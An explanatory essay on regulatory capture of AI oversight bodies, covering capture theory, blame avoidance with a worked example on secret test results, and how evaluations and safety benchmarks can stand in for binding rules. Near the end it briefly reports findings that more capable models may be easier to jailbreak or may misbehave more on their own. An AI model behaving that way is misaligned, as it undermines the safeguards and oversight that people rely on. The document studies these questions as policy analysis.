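# Regulatory capture in AI safety: when oversight bodies manage public perception instead of preventing deployment risks

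## What is regulatory capture, and what would it mean for an AI safety body?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's influence on policymakers leads to policy that goes against the public interest. Economists and political scientists developed the idea by studying railroads, airlines, trucking and banks. More recently, commentators have applied it to the bodies that oversee artificial intelligence, including those that test frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) before companies release them. One worry is that such a body could reassure the public without reducing deployment risk, which is the risk of harm from releasing or using an AI system, whether inside or outside the company that made it.

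*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers through particular mechanisms. This is narrower than the common usage, in which people often call a regulator captured if it seems too friendly with companies. The paper lists fifteen mechanisms, including lobbying, hiring officials away from government, and controlling the information a regulator depends on. The bad outcome can lie in the rules themselves, their enforcement, or the design of the agency, such as a budget too small for the job.

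Capture requires both company influence and harm to the public. In 2026 OpenAI asked US policymakers to give more money and support to the government's own AI testing centre, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). OpenAI was trying to shape policy, but if policymakers agreed and the testing improved, the public would benefit, so this wouldn't be capture. Now suppose a government tester with a handful of staff and one week to examine a model misses a dangerous flaw, which later hurts people. However serious, that failure isn't capture if no company helped cause the short deadline or the small staff.

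The term "public interest" in the definition is hard to pin down. When Wei and colleagues asked policy experts in 17 interviews what AI regulation should aim for, the experts named 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but the goals also included innovation, competitiveness and legal certainty. Someone who prioritizes preventing harm may well see a rule that prioritizes innovation as a sign of capture. So anyone who alleges capture has to state and defend a view of the public interest.

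### From shutting out rivals to weakening the rules

The modern theory starts with an economist at the University of Chicago. In 1971 George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation*, attacked the view that governments regulate mainly to protect the public. As a rule, he wrote, regulation is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". (The phrase "regulatory capture" appears nowhere in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out, although hardly anyone now discusses capture without citing it.)

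Stigler argued that an industry with political power has reason to prefer rules to cash, because subsidies attract competitors. If the government pays a subsidy to every oil refiner, new refiners appear and the old ones have to share. A rule that keeps newcomers out avoids this problem. He therefore proposed that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry to its own market. He cited the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then licensed US airlines and had not allowed a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. His other examples came from trucking. Truckers were filing more than 5,000 applications a year for new interstate certificates, but the number of licensed carriers kept falling even as freight grew. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

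Stigler argues that voters put up with this mostly because holding a referendum on every quota and licence would take too much time and money. Voters instead give their representatives wide discretion, and an industry with a great deal at stake can influence them in a way that scattered consumers can't.

Stigler also ran a statistical test on states' weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where the average railroad shipment travelled farther, which meant that trucks threatened the railroads less. Together these three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The results are consistent with his theory but also with others. He included road quality because the public would worry about heavy trucks damaging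 poor highways, so by his own account the rules partly reflected a public concern.

Stigler described what later writers call entry-barrier capture, in which established firms obtain strict rules that keep competitors out. Wei and colleagues note that most people who bring up regulatory capture in debates about AI mean this version. Critics usually argue that large AI companies favour licensing because small rivals couldn't afford the licence.

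By 2006, economists had developed more models of capture, which Dal Bó reviewed in *Regulatory Capture*. In three-tier models, a legislature relies on a regulator to find out what a firm knows about its own business, and the firm can gain if the regulator hides damaging information it finds. The same three tiers exist in AI, where a developer usually knows far more about its model than any outside tester does. Dal Bó also covered revolving doors, lobbying by supplying information, coercive pressure, and influence over committees. Despite this range of theory, he called empirical work on the causes and consequences of capture "scarce".

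The next large revision came from *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014), which included the reverse of Stigler's case, in which firms use their influence to get weak rules, weak enforcement or no rules at all. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture; weakening capture is a plainer name. In the book's *Conclusion*, they judge that it is probably now much more common than the entry-barrier kind. Much modern regulation concerns health, safety and the environment and applies across many industries at once, so a typical firm sees it as a cost to reduce and has little chance of using it against rivals. Firms also find it easier to unite behind lighter rules, which help all of them, than behind an entry barrier that helps some and hurts others.

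Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar with a chapter in the same book, rejects the wider meaning. He argues that "capture" is no longer a useful word if firms now mostly fight regulation instead of controlling it. Moss and Carpenter agree with him about the facts but keep the word. The wider meaning seems more useful for AI, because most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared rules that were too weak, or no rules, and a definition that covered only licensing schemes would exclude that main fear.

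Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree, and a footnote to their conclusion expresses this in simple algebra. Let *B* be the benefits of a regulation, *K* its costs, and *C* the loss that capture causes. The regulation is worth having if *B* − *K* reaches some threshold *η*. Capture is weak if *B* − *K* − *C* still reaches the threshold, and strong if it falls short. Suppose a testing regime has benefits of 10, costs of 4, and a threshold of zero. If capture causes a loss of 3, it is weak, and the public should keep the regime and try to repair it. If the loss is 7, capture is strong, and the public would do better to scrap the regime or replace it entirely. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare and weak capture close to universal. If they are right, it is often more useful to ask how much loss capture causes, and whether the regulation is still worth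 having, than to ask whether an agency is captured.

Carpenter and Moss require stronger proof of capture than most. Their definition covers only regulation that is "consistently or repeatedly" directed away from the public interest, and it requires that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about, so benefiting from a rule is not enough. They concede that this standard will miss some real cases, but they think wrongly diagnosing capture is the more common mistake. In 1927, for example, the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast band. Scholars long treated this as a classic case of capture because existing stations gained from having fewer competitors. When Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examined the historical record, they found essentially no evidence that broadcasters had pressed for the decision improperly, and found that every major interest group, including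 listeners, had supported it.

### The bodies that oversee AI

Stigler's regulators could set prices and refuse licences. Most of the bodies that examine frontier models can do neither.

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, is part of the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute, and since 2026 its official name has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers, and nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to heed its findings, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Britain's AI Security Institute has more money and staff but also lacks direct regulatory powers.

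The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, a binding law that lets the Commission demand information and impose fines. Some US states have their own laws. California's law, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and the state's attorney general can take violators to court. Third-party evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, are outside both government and the developers. They test models or review a company's safety claims, generally with whatever access the company agrees to give.

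The form capture could take depends on what a body can do for the companies it oversees. A captured regulator with legal power can write rules that only the biggest companies can meet, or it can leave its rules unenforced. A testing institute without legal power can't shut anyone out of the market, but it decides which dangers to look for, how hard to look, and what to tell ministers and the public. A company could gain if the institute were lenient on any of these, so the main risk is that capture would weaken the institute's testing and reporting.

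Third-party evaluators do not make policy, so a company that pressures one has not yet captured anything as Wei and colleagues define capture. They class this as indirect capture, which is complete only when the evaluator's skewed work skews what policymakers do. A flattering review that no official relies on may mislead customers, but it is not regulatory capture under this definition.

### Reducing a risk and reducing its appearance

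An oversight body can reduce a deployment risk, the appearance of risk, or both. If a government tester finds a way around a model's safeguards and privately tells the developer, who fixes the fault before release, the risk falls without making the public feel any safer. If the developer instead releases the model unchanged and the tester announces that it has "completed an evaluation", people may feel safer even though the risk remains the same.

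Car safety regulation in the United States is a fair example of both reassuring the public and preventing harm. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside into walls, publishes the results, and sets national standards, according to ABC News. Buyers have good reason to feel reassured, because manufacturers can't simply ignore the standards.

Outsiders often find it hard to tell which of these has happened. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and said it had done more than 40 evaluations so far. The tests, unlike the announcement, might make models safer if developers changed their models or held them back because of what the testers found. The number of evaluations doesn't show whether this happened; outsiders would need to know how many releases went differently as a result.

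Perception management is any action that changes how safe a technology looks, or how competent its overseer looks, whether or not the risk also changes. It isn't inherently wrong. If a system is safe, the public should know, and a body that honestly publishes an alarming result is also changing perceptions, by making the technology look less safe. Perception management becomes a problem when it reassures people more than the technology's actual safety justifies.

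Supervision that is mostly for show is capture only when industry influence made it that way. An agency might also exaggerate its vigilance to protect its budget or reputation, with no company involved. In 1892, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, explained why an industry might welcome weak supervision. He advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the young federal railroad regulator. Olney wrote that the commission met the popular demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that in time it would become "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people".

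Once a commission exists to meet the public's demand that someone watch the railroads, the demand for anything tougher fades, and the railroads carry on much as before. Scholars have quoted the letter for decades as proof that the railroads controlled the commission. Carpenter and Moss object, surely rightly, that it proves only what one lawyer with a stake in the outcome expected to happen. They do accept part of his reasoning, that an industry can answer its critics simply by pointing out that a regulator exists.

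Three other things can look like capture from a distance:

- **An ordinary tradeoff.** Officials knowingly accept some risk for the sake of a benefit, for instance by letting a company release a model that helps both attackers and defenders of computer networks because they expect the defenders to gain more.
- **Political control.** Elected leaders or their appointees direct the body, and industry may not even like the result: when White House officials told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing its assessments, OpenAI was among the companies arguing for preserving the centre's power, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.
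- **Lack of capacity.** The body has too little money, staff or legal power to do the job; CAISI's regular allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

Underfunding can itself be a result of capture, as when companies lobby to keep an agency's budget small and the agency then misses something it would have caught with more money. The size of the budget doesn't show whether this happened, so the evidence has to come from how the budget was set.

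## Why would a safety agency protect its image instead of reducing the risk?

A safety agency can put its image ahead of safety even when it is well funded and no company is pressuring it. Its officials want to keep their budget, their powers and the public's trust, and the best way to keep them is sometimes not the best way to protect the public.

In *A theory of risk colonization*, Rothstein, Huber and Gaskell (2006) distinguish societal risks, which threaten people and their environment, from institutional risks, which threaten the regulator or the legitimacy of its rules and methods. For example, contaminated meat is a societal risk, while a scandal over why inspectors missed it is an institutional risk.

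Every regulator misses things, and if nobody checks its work, those failures can stay hidden until it is too late. Henry Rothstein, writing in LSE's magazine *Risk&Regulation* (2006), gives the example of the failure to enforce controls on mad cow disease in British abattoirs in the early 1990s. Demands for openness expose such failures. This ought to improve regulation, but it also gives the regulator more to fear.

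Rothstein and colleagues expect officials to respond at first by describing their work in terms of risk. An official who has always said that some small chance of failure remains is in a better position when a failure occurs. Later, protecting the institution starts to affect which dangers officials focus on. Rothstein suggests that fear of a front-page exposé may lead regulators to focus on a problem, while a lack of public interest lets them neglect it. He mentions local authorities that took down hanging baskets although there had been no accidents. On this theory, an agency's effort will follow potential embarrassment as well as potential harm. These are mostly suggestions for research, and Rothstein adds that self-protection can also improve safety if it pushes officials to make sounder decisions.

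### Audiences, blame and reassurance

Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), is the fullest account of how an agency's image shapes its work. An agency has a reputation with several audiences, and they want different things. Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette in *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010) that the public trusts the FDA because people believe it has kept them safe and usually "gets it right". Drug companies want quick decisions, as do patients who have no treatment, and politicians hear from all these groups.

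In an earlier article, *Protection without Capture* (2004), Carpenter notes that a good reputation can bring an agency public support, wider powers and protection from political attack, and help it recruit and keep good staff. The FDA's refusal to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, helped it win much more discretion in a 1962 law. But Carpenter also points out that the FDA may share the credit for safe drugs with companies that improved their products. So an agency's reputation can rise or fall without any change in how well it works.

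The protests of AIDS activists show that the pressure on an agency depends on whom people blame. When the FDA was reviewing the drug ddI, protesters swamped its headquarters, and it approved the drug quickly. To protest the price of AIDS drugs, activists chained themselves to the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, and the maker of AZT cut the drug's price from $8,000 to $6,400. The FDA's slow and costly reviews may well have raised drug prices too, but patients didn't hold the agency responsible for that.

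Carpenter's account predicts that an agency will be strict about dangers that its main audiences would notice and blame on it, and will decide faster when an organised audience is waiting for the decision. A reviewer in Issues in Science and Technology (*Drug Kingpin*) admired the book as history but found it less useful for explaining why regulators act as they do. That complaint has some force, because almost any decision pleases somebody, so the theory can explain almost any decision after the fact. To test it, a researcher has to say in advance which audience matters most and which mistakes that audience will notice.

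Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argues that politicians usually care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. To avoid blame, politicians keep awkward questions off the agenda, find scapegoats, pass hard decisions to others, or join whichever side is winning. They will even give up decision-making power that could earn them credit.

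Appointed officials have reasons to avoid blame similar to those Weaver described for politicians. The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants* reports Don Moynihan and Poul Nielsen's finding that elected officials who saw performance data were more willing to hold bureaucrats responsible, but only when the results were poor. Safety officials are in a worse position than most because nobody can point to the accidents they prevented. If Weaver's argument also applies to AI oversight, a body that tests AI models would rather publish measurements and leave the release decision to someone else than say that a model should not be released.

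Hood, in *The Blame Game* (2011), sorts the ways of avoiding blame into three groups, which have different effects on risk. Presentational strategies include winning the argument, drawing a line under the matter, changing the subject and keeping a low profile. These alone don't reduce the risk. Agency strategies (here "agency" means who acts) hand the task to another body, which may do it better or worse. Policy or operational strategies change how the organisation works, for instance by having staff follow a fixed procedure they can later point to. This also makes the public safer if the procedure is good. Hood sees some value in blame avoidance, since it can help clarify who is responsible for what.

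The direct evidence on safety regulators is thin. *Risk regulation under pressure* (Hood and Rothstein, 2001) examined six British systems of risk regulation and found that only three had faced substantial pressure to be more open. Those three responded in different ways, but the overall pattern fitted a model in which preventing blame played a large part. Dodging blame can also backfire. In survey experiments, *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here* (Miller and Reeves, 2022) found that elected leaders who accepted blame in a crisis kept more public support than those who deflected it. That finding may not apply to agency heads, who don't face voters, or to warnings given before a disaster.

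In *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960), the political scientist Murray Edelman explained why reassurance often keeps the public quiet while business regulation fails to deliver what it promised. In his account, small organised groups keep track of what they actually get, such as licences, prices or exemptions. The unorganised public can't easily check, so it takes comfort from signs that somebody is in charge, such as a new law or a commission, and stops pressing.

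Edelman would therefore expect the most reassurance where people are worried and can't judge results for themselves, while the practical benefits go to organised groups. Richard Olney described the same mechanism to his railroad client in 1892, but in Edelman's account no lawyer has to plan it. A foreword to Edelman's *Political Language* (1977) gives a later, stronger version of his view, in which public bureaucracies are better at shaping beliefs about their work than at solving the chronic problems they exist to solve.

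Reassurance isn't always misleading, though. Langlois (2009), in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics*, connects Edelman's book with legal scholar Amitai Aviram's idea of "bias arbitrage", in which someone benefits by narrowing the gap between a real risk and the public's perception of it. An official who calms fears of a safe product helps the public, even if the official also gains.

### A worked example: blame and secrecy

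Suppose an agency must decide whether a company may release an AI model now or has to wait. In this invented example, release brings a 2% chance of 1,000 units of harm to society, and delay loses society 15 units of benefits. The expected harm from release is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 units, which exceeds the 15 lost by waiting, so society should wait. Much the same reasoning applies to a tester that can only decide whether to issue a warning.

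The agency's leaders face a different calculation. If they order a delay, the company and its customers complain, and the agency suffers 5 in blame. If the model does harm and people trace it to the agency's decision, the agency suffers 300. Suppose the test results are secret, so people trace only half of such harms. The expected blame for approving the release is then 0.02 × 0.5 × 300 = 3, which is less than the 5 for ordering a delay, so the agency approves the release.

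If the agency had already published its testers' warning, people would trace every harm to the decision. The expected blame would be 0.02 × 300 = 6, and the agency would wait.

| Whose costs | Cost of waiting | Expected cost of release | Better choice | Waits if the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 15 | 20 | Wait | 1.5% |
| Agency, warning secret | 5 | 3 | Release | 3.3% |
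| Agency, warning public | 5 | 6 | Wait | 1.7% |

The agency knows the same facts whether the warning is public or secret, and nobody has bribed or threatened it. Secrecy only shifts some of the consequences of a mistake from the agency to the public. The last column shows the chance of harm at which each choice switches from releasing the model to holding it back. When the warning is secret, the agency releases any model whose chance of harm is below 3.3%, although society would want it to hold back any model above 1.5%.

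If the leaders can choose whether to publish, they can expect less blame by keeping quiet. In secret they would approve and expect 3 in blame, whereas after publication they would wait and receive 5. Publication would reduce society's loss from 20 to 15. With these blame figures, the agency prefers secrecy whenever publication would change its decision. A weak test can have the same effect, since testers who never look for the danger leave no warning on file. The White House's order that CAISI stop publishing moved the centre closer to the secret case, whatever the reasons for it.

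Officials sometimes have good reason to keep the details of a model's weakness secret, because they could help an attacker. But secrecy can also make a delay harder to defend, because an agency that can't explain itself looks obstructive. If publishing a short warning cut the blame for delay from 5 to 2, the agency would wait even if people traced only half of the harms, because the blame for those harms would be 3.

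### When image makes an agency stricter

Publishing the warning doesn't guarantee that the agency makes the right decision. In a variation of the example, the chance of harm is 1% and the agency receives 700 in blame if people trace a harm to it. Releasing the model is better for society, because the expected harm is 10 and the loss from delay is 15. But once its warning is public, the agency expects 7 in blame for release and 5 for delay, so it holds the model back.

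Drug approval is the usual example of this kind of caution. Patients hurt by a drug can point to the decision to approve it, but when patients die waiting for a good drug, often nobody they leave behind knows that a faster review would have saved them. Mary Olson, quoted by Carpenter, judged in 1995 that the threat of consumer complaints seemed to influence the FDA more than industry complaints did. An agency like that may be too strict or about right, but it clearly isn't ignoring danger to protect its image.

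*Protection without Capture* models this caution formally, and its result challenges the practice of inferring capture from who benefits. Carpenter assumes that a regulator loses reputation in proportion to the harm its approved products do, and that a recall can't restore that reputation because observers will conclude that the approval was a mistake. The regulator therefore has a reason to wait and learn more before approving a product.

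Let *µ* be a product's danger, meaning the rate at which it harms people. Before any tests, the regulator's estimate is *m*, with variance *s* (a measure of its uncertainty). Tests lasting a time *t* then produce a total observed harm *x*, with random noise of variance *σ*² per unit of time. Bayes' rule gives the updated estimate and the uncertainty that remains:

- estimate = (*m*/*s* + *x*/*σ*²) ÷ (1/*s* + *t*/*σ*²)
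- remaining uncertainty *S* = 1 ÷ (1/*s* + *t*/*σ*²)

If *s* and *σ*² both equal 1, uncertainty falls from 1 at the start to 1/2 after one unit of time and 1/4 after three.

The regulator approves once estimated danger falls to a threshold. After unlimited time to learn, that threshold would be *δA*, where *A* is the political payoff from approval and *δ* is a discount rate that makes a one-off payoff comparable with a continuing rate of harm. Until then, the regulator sets a lower threshold, and the gap depends on how much it still has to learn (*S*). As *S* shrinks, the threshold rises towards *δA* and approval gets easier, even if the regulator is neutral about risk and has no favourites.

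Part of a product's danger comes from the firm that makes it, and the regulator learns about the firm from its earlier products. Carpenter sets the uncertainty about an unknown firm at 1. For a firm with three approved products and none pending, his formula gives 1 ÷ (1 + 3) = 1/4. If uncertainty about the product itself is also 1, total uncertainty at the start of review is 2 for the unknown firm and 1.25 for the familiar one. The familiar firm can therefore expect quicker approval, and big firms gain most because they submit more products. This holds, up to a point, even if the familiar firm's safety record is worse than average.

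Carpenter assumes that patients who already have a treatment stop pressing for new ones, which gives early entrants another advantage. If the first drug for a disease cures half of the patients, a second that would cure 60% can help only 60% of the remaining half, or 30% of the original group. Leaving aside other drugs on the way, the agency gains less politically from approving the second drug, so it reviews the better drug more slowly.

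Stigler's followers read these advantages for large, established firms as signs of capture, but Carpenter shows that they can arise even when no company has influenced the regulator. To test whether the regulator's familiarity with large firms explains their advantage, he proposes checking whether the advantage shrinks or disappears after accounting for how many products each firm has submitted before. A 1995 US government audit found shorter reviews for firms with more submissions. But this test can't fully separate familiarity from capture, because firms that submit often also have more chances to make friends at the agency.

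The model takes the flow of products as given, and it covers approval, which few AI oversight bodies have the power to grant. Still, a government tester that has examined ten AI models from one developer will probably test the eleventh faster than it would test a new developer's first, and that difference alone would be poor evidence of capture. Relying on familiarity with a developer may be less safe for AI than for drugs, since a developer's new AI model can have dangerous abilities that its older ones lacked.

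### How industry influence and image reinforce each other

Regulators and companies in dangerous industries need each other. Lodge and Hood (2024) point out that regulators can use a company's technical knowledge to fill gaps in their own, while the company relies on the regulator's approval for its "social licence" to keep operating. Both benefit when the public believes that the regulator is competent and the product is safe, so a serious failure hurts both if it becomes public.

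In the worked example, a company would need little influence to change the outcome. The agency waits when its warning is public, because the expected blame is 6 for approval and 5 for delay. It would approve if the company's lobbying raised the blame for delay to 7, perhaps by persuading ministers that delay was handing the market to foreign rivals. The company could instead make confidentiality a condition of access to its model, which would keep the warning secret and lower the expected blame for approval to 3. Either tactic could produce capture as Wei and colleagues define it, although the officials might feel they were only being careful.

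Carpenter's model includes a similar interaction. He multiplies the payoff from approval by the firm's political clout, and finds that clout and early market entry each increase the advantage gained from the other. Suppose the payoffs from the first and second drugs are 50 and 25. Doubling both firms' clout raises the payoffs to 100 and 50, so the gap grows from 25 to 50. A large firm may therefore owe its quick approval partly to influence and partly to ordinary caution, and the approval time alone won't show how much came from each.

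Concern for image can also make officials examine a product closely before its release, because they fear approving something dangerous. But once it is released, admitting that it is dangerous would mean admitting they were wrong to approve it, so they share the company's interest in treating early reports of harm as minor. An agency with a dual mandate, a legal duty to promote the industry as well as police it, has even more reason to play down those reports.

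But companies don't always want a lenient regulator. If customers know that an agency never refuses anyone, its approval does little to reassure them, so a company with a safe product may prefer a regulator known for being tough. That preference is probably weaker in AI, because most users of AI models can't tell a demanding test from an easy one.

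## How can talk of safety take the place of binding rules?

A company that tests its own models, publishes the results and promises to act on them may persuade lawmakers that a binding rule isn't needed yet, even if the tests are good. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines technology that companies present as protecting the public and that also shapes how the law treats those companies.

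### Avoiding the law and changing it

Yew and Judge take their framework from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who in 2003 studied file-sharing networks such as Napster and KaZaA. Programmers had designed these networks partly to get round copyright law, and Wu concluded that firms can use computer code to reduce the burden a law places on them. A firm uses a mechanism of avoidance when it makes breaches harder to detect, or switches to conduct that has the same effect but falls outside the legal definition. It uses a mechanism of change when it gets the law itself softened. Roughly, if the burden is the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size, avoidance lowers the chance and change lowers the size. By change Wu meant mainly lobbying, but Yew and Judge add that a technique can also soften the law.

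Their examples of avoidance concern data. In 2018 Google and Mastercard agreed to match online advertisements with purchases in shops, using encrypted records, and Google learned which advertisements led to sales. Privacy laws generally cover data that identifies people, so the encryption gave the companies grounds to argue that those laws didn't apply. In 2021 Google told the EU that privacy technology would make it hard to "demonstrate compliance with dataset requirements" in the draft AI Act. One such technology, federated learning, trains a model on users' devices so that the raw data never reaches the company.

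The examples of change are closer to AI safety. Companies present open models, which anyone can download and modify, as good for innovation, and in 2021 Google asked the EU to leave open-source software out of the AI Act for that reason. The final Act exempts free and open-source systems, apart from high-risk uses and a few others, though Google's request may not have caused the exemption. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta, IBM and Oracle, wanted similar exceptions in SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest models. Such exemptions give companies a reason to use the word "open" loosely, and Yew and Judge point to the dispute over whether Meta's Llama models are open.

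Alignment techniques train a model to behave as people intend. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for instance, AI models check the outputs of other models against written principles. Yew and Judge worry that officials will accept automated checking in place of human oversight, and that nobody will know whom to hold liable when it fails. Their main evidence is documents in which the European Parliament's archive unit wrote that Constitutional AI "ensures" that a model follows its rules. This is the weakest part of the paper, because an archive office's excessive faith in a technique doesn't show that a regulator would give up a rule.

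### The "nascent" science of evaluation

Evaluations matter most for the bodies that oversee AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework of if-then commitments, under which the company will add certain protections if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. The companies describe the tests as rigorous (OpenAI calls its own "science-backed"), and government institutes and third-party evaluators lend them more authority.

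But when lawmakers consider binding rules, companies stress how young the science is. In 2023 OpenAI urged governments to help develop "nascent" practices for evaluating risks and capabilities. In 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote about SB 1047 that the newness of the science "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

Yew and Judge describe the result as a feedback loop between two arguments. The first is that the tests are rigorous, so the public can rely on voluntary commitments. The second is that the science is young and needs more research before it can support a law. That research makes the tests look more rigorous, which strengthens the first argument, and no legal duty is ever imposed.

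The two claims can both be true, though, because a test may be good enough to warn a company of danger and still too crude to settle a court case. Amodei's objection to prescriptive rules left room for other kinds, and he later wrote to California's governor that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he added that Anthropic wasn't certain of this. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, regards that letter as foot-dragging. A company would show bad faith more clearly if it cited the immaturity of the science to oppose every legal duty, including duties that don't depend on the tests, such as reporting accidents.

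Yew and Judge argue that anyone who judges these techniques only by their stated purpose will overlook their effect on the law. They don't argue that the techniques fail to protect people, or that companies necessarily misdescribe them. They also don't identify a particular rule that lawmakers dropped because they trusted evaluations, so the paper describes how evaluations could lead to capture but doesn't establish a case of it.

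### Ethics washing and symbolic compliance

Rodrigo Ochigame raised the same suspicion earlier about AI ethics in *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, 2019), arguing that technology companies promoted "ethical AI" to avoid legal restrictions. Ochigame spent 14 months as a graduate researcher in the MIT Media Lab's AI ethics group. The article distinguishes three options for a controversial technology: voluntary principles with no law behind them, a moderate law requiring technical adjustments that don't hurt profits much, and a law that restricts or bans its use. Companies tend to accept either of the first two and to oppose bans.

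In 2019, for example, San Francisco and three other cities banned facial recognition. Microsoft meanwhile lobbied for milder laws that would require tests for bias, most notably in Washington state. Such a test may well make a system fairer, but it doesn't address whether the police should have the system at all.

Ochigame saw something similar at the Partnership on AI, a group that five large technology companies founded in 2016. In a statement on California's bail law, the group listed minimum requirements for software that predicts which defendants are risky to release. Ochigame and several colleagues thought that courts shouldn't use the software at all. The lab's director, Joichi Ito, complained privately that the partnership tended to "water down stuff we try to say". Ochigame had inside knowledge but was a committed opponent of the software, and concedes that none of the group's major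 companies sold such software. The case therefore shows how a discussion can move from whether to use a technology to how to use it, but it is little evidence about the role of profit.

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, warns against dismissing ethics as public relations because companies use it that way. The warning applies equally to safety testing, because a company may gain politically from a test that also found a real flaw.

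Binding rules don't automatically solve the problem, because companies can respond to a law with symbolic measures too. The sociologist Lauren Edelman (not Murray Edelman, who wrote about political reassurance) studied how companies responded after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work. She explains in *Working Law* that the law was broad and ambiguous, so managers played a large part in deciding what it meant in practice. Companies wrote anti-harassment policies and set up grievance procedures. *When organizations rule*, by Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, found that people inside companies, and later judges, came to see these structures as signs of compliance.

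In *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman analysed a representative sample of federal discrimination rulings from the law's first 35 years. Employers were much more likely to win when judges took the existence of such structures as a sign of fairness without examining whether they worked. Some of those employers may have had better cases, so we can't tell from this result how many rulings the deference changed.

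In comments on *Working Law* on De Gruyter Brill's website, Kimberly Krawiec identifies three conditions that favour symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, no clear measure of outcomes, and intermediaries who interpret the law for companies. She had financial regulation in mind, but at least the second condition also applies to AI. California requires the largest developers to publish safety plans, but there is no agreed measure of how much safer a plan makes a model. If courts came to treat the existence of a plan as proof of care, a developer could comply fully without changing any of its releases.

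### Safetywashing

A benchmark, a standard set of scored questions or tasks, can also become a symbol of safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines whether good scores on safety benchmarks reflect safety work or just a more capable model. If capability explains the scores, a company can train a bigger model and advertise its higher score as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing.

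The researchers first gave each model a single capability score. They took 12 benchmarks of general ability, standardised the results, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation among the 26 chat models they studied. They then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark, with scores arranged so that higher always meant safer. They used the Spearman correlation, which is 100% if two rankings match exactly, zero if they are unrelated and −100% if one reverses the other. For comparison, pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%.

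| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists human-written tricks for evading safeguards | −31.4% |
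| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks closely tracked capability, sometimes because of the scoring formula. One example is calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A model that is 90% sure and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is 60% sure and right 60% of the time. Root-mean-square calibration error is zero for both. The Brier score, on which lower is also better, adds a term *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of being right, so the more accurate model gets 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the other gets 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Across language models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, compared with 20.1% for root-mean-square calibration error.

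If more capable models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users are better off. But when a safety score correlates strongly with general capability, a higher score is poor evidence that the company did anything special for safety. The same growth in capability also brings more of the dangerous knowledge that WMDP measures.

Later work suggests that correlations between safety benchmarks and other tests depend heavily on the metric and the models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines R-Judge, which tests whether a model can tell safe from unsafe records of AI agents' actions. Scores on a general knowledge test correlated at 0.71 with average accuracy on the safe and unsafe records, but at only 0.16 with the share of safe records that a model correctly judged safe. The paper also found an apparent tradeoff between R-Judge and another safety benchmark, AgentHarm,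 across seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but it vanished across 18 models (0.02).

Benchmarks differ even on whether more capable models are safer. *LPS-Bench* (2026) reports that they generally are on long computer tasks, though capability doesn't guarantee safety. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), which covers 40 benchmarks, describes preliminary evidence from several of them that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. The percentages that Ren and colleagues found are now mostly of historical interest, but their advice to publish each safety benchmark's correlation with capability still seems right.

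### Waiting for better evidence

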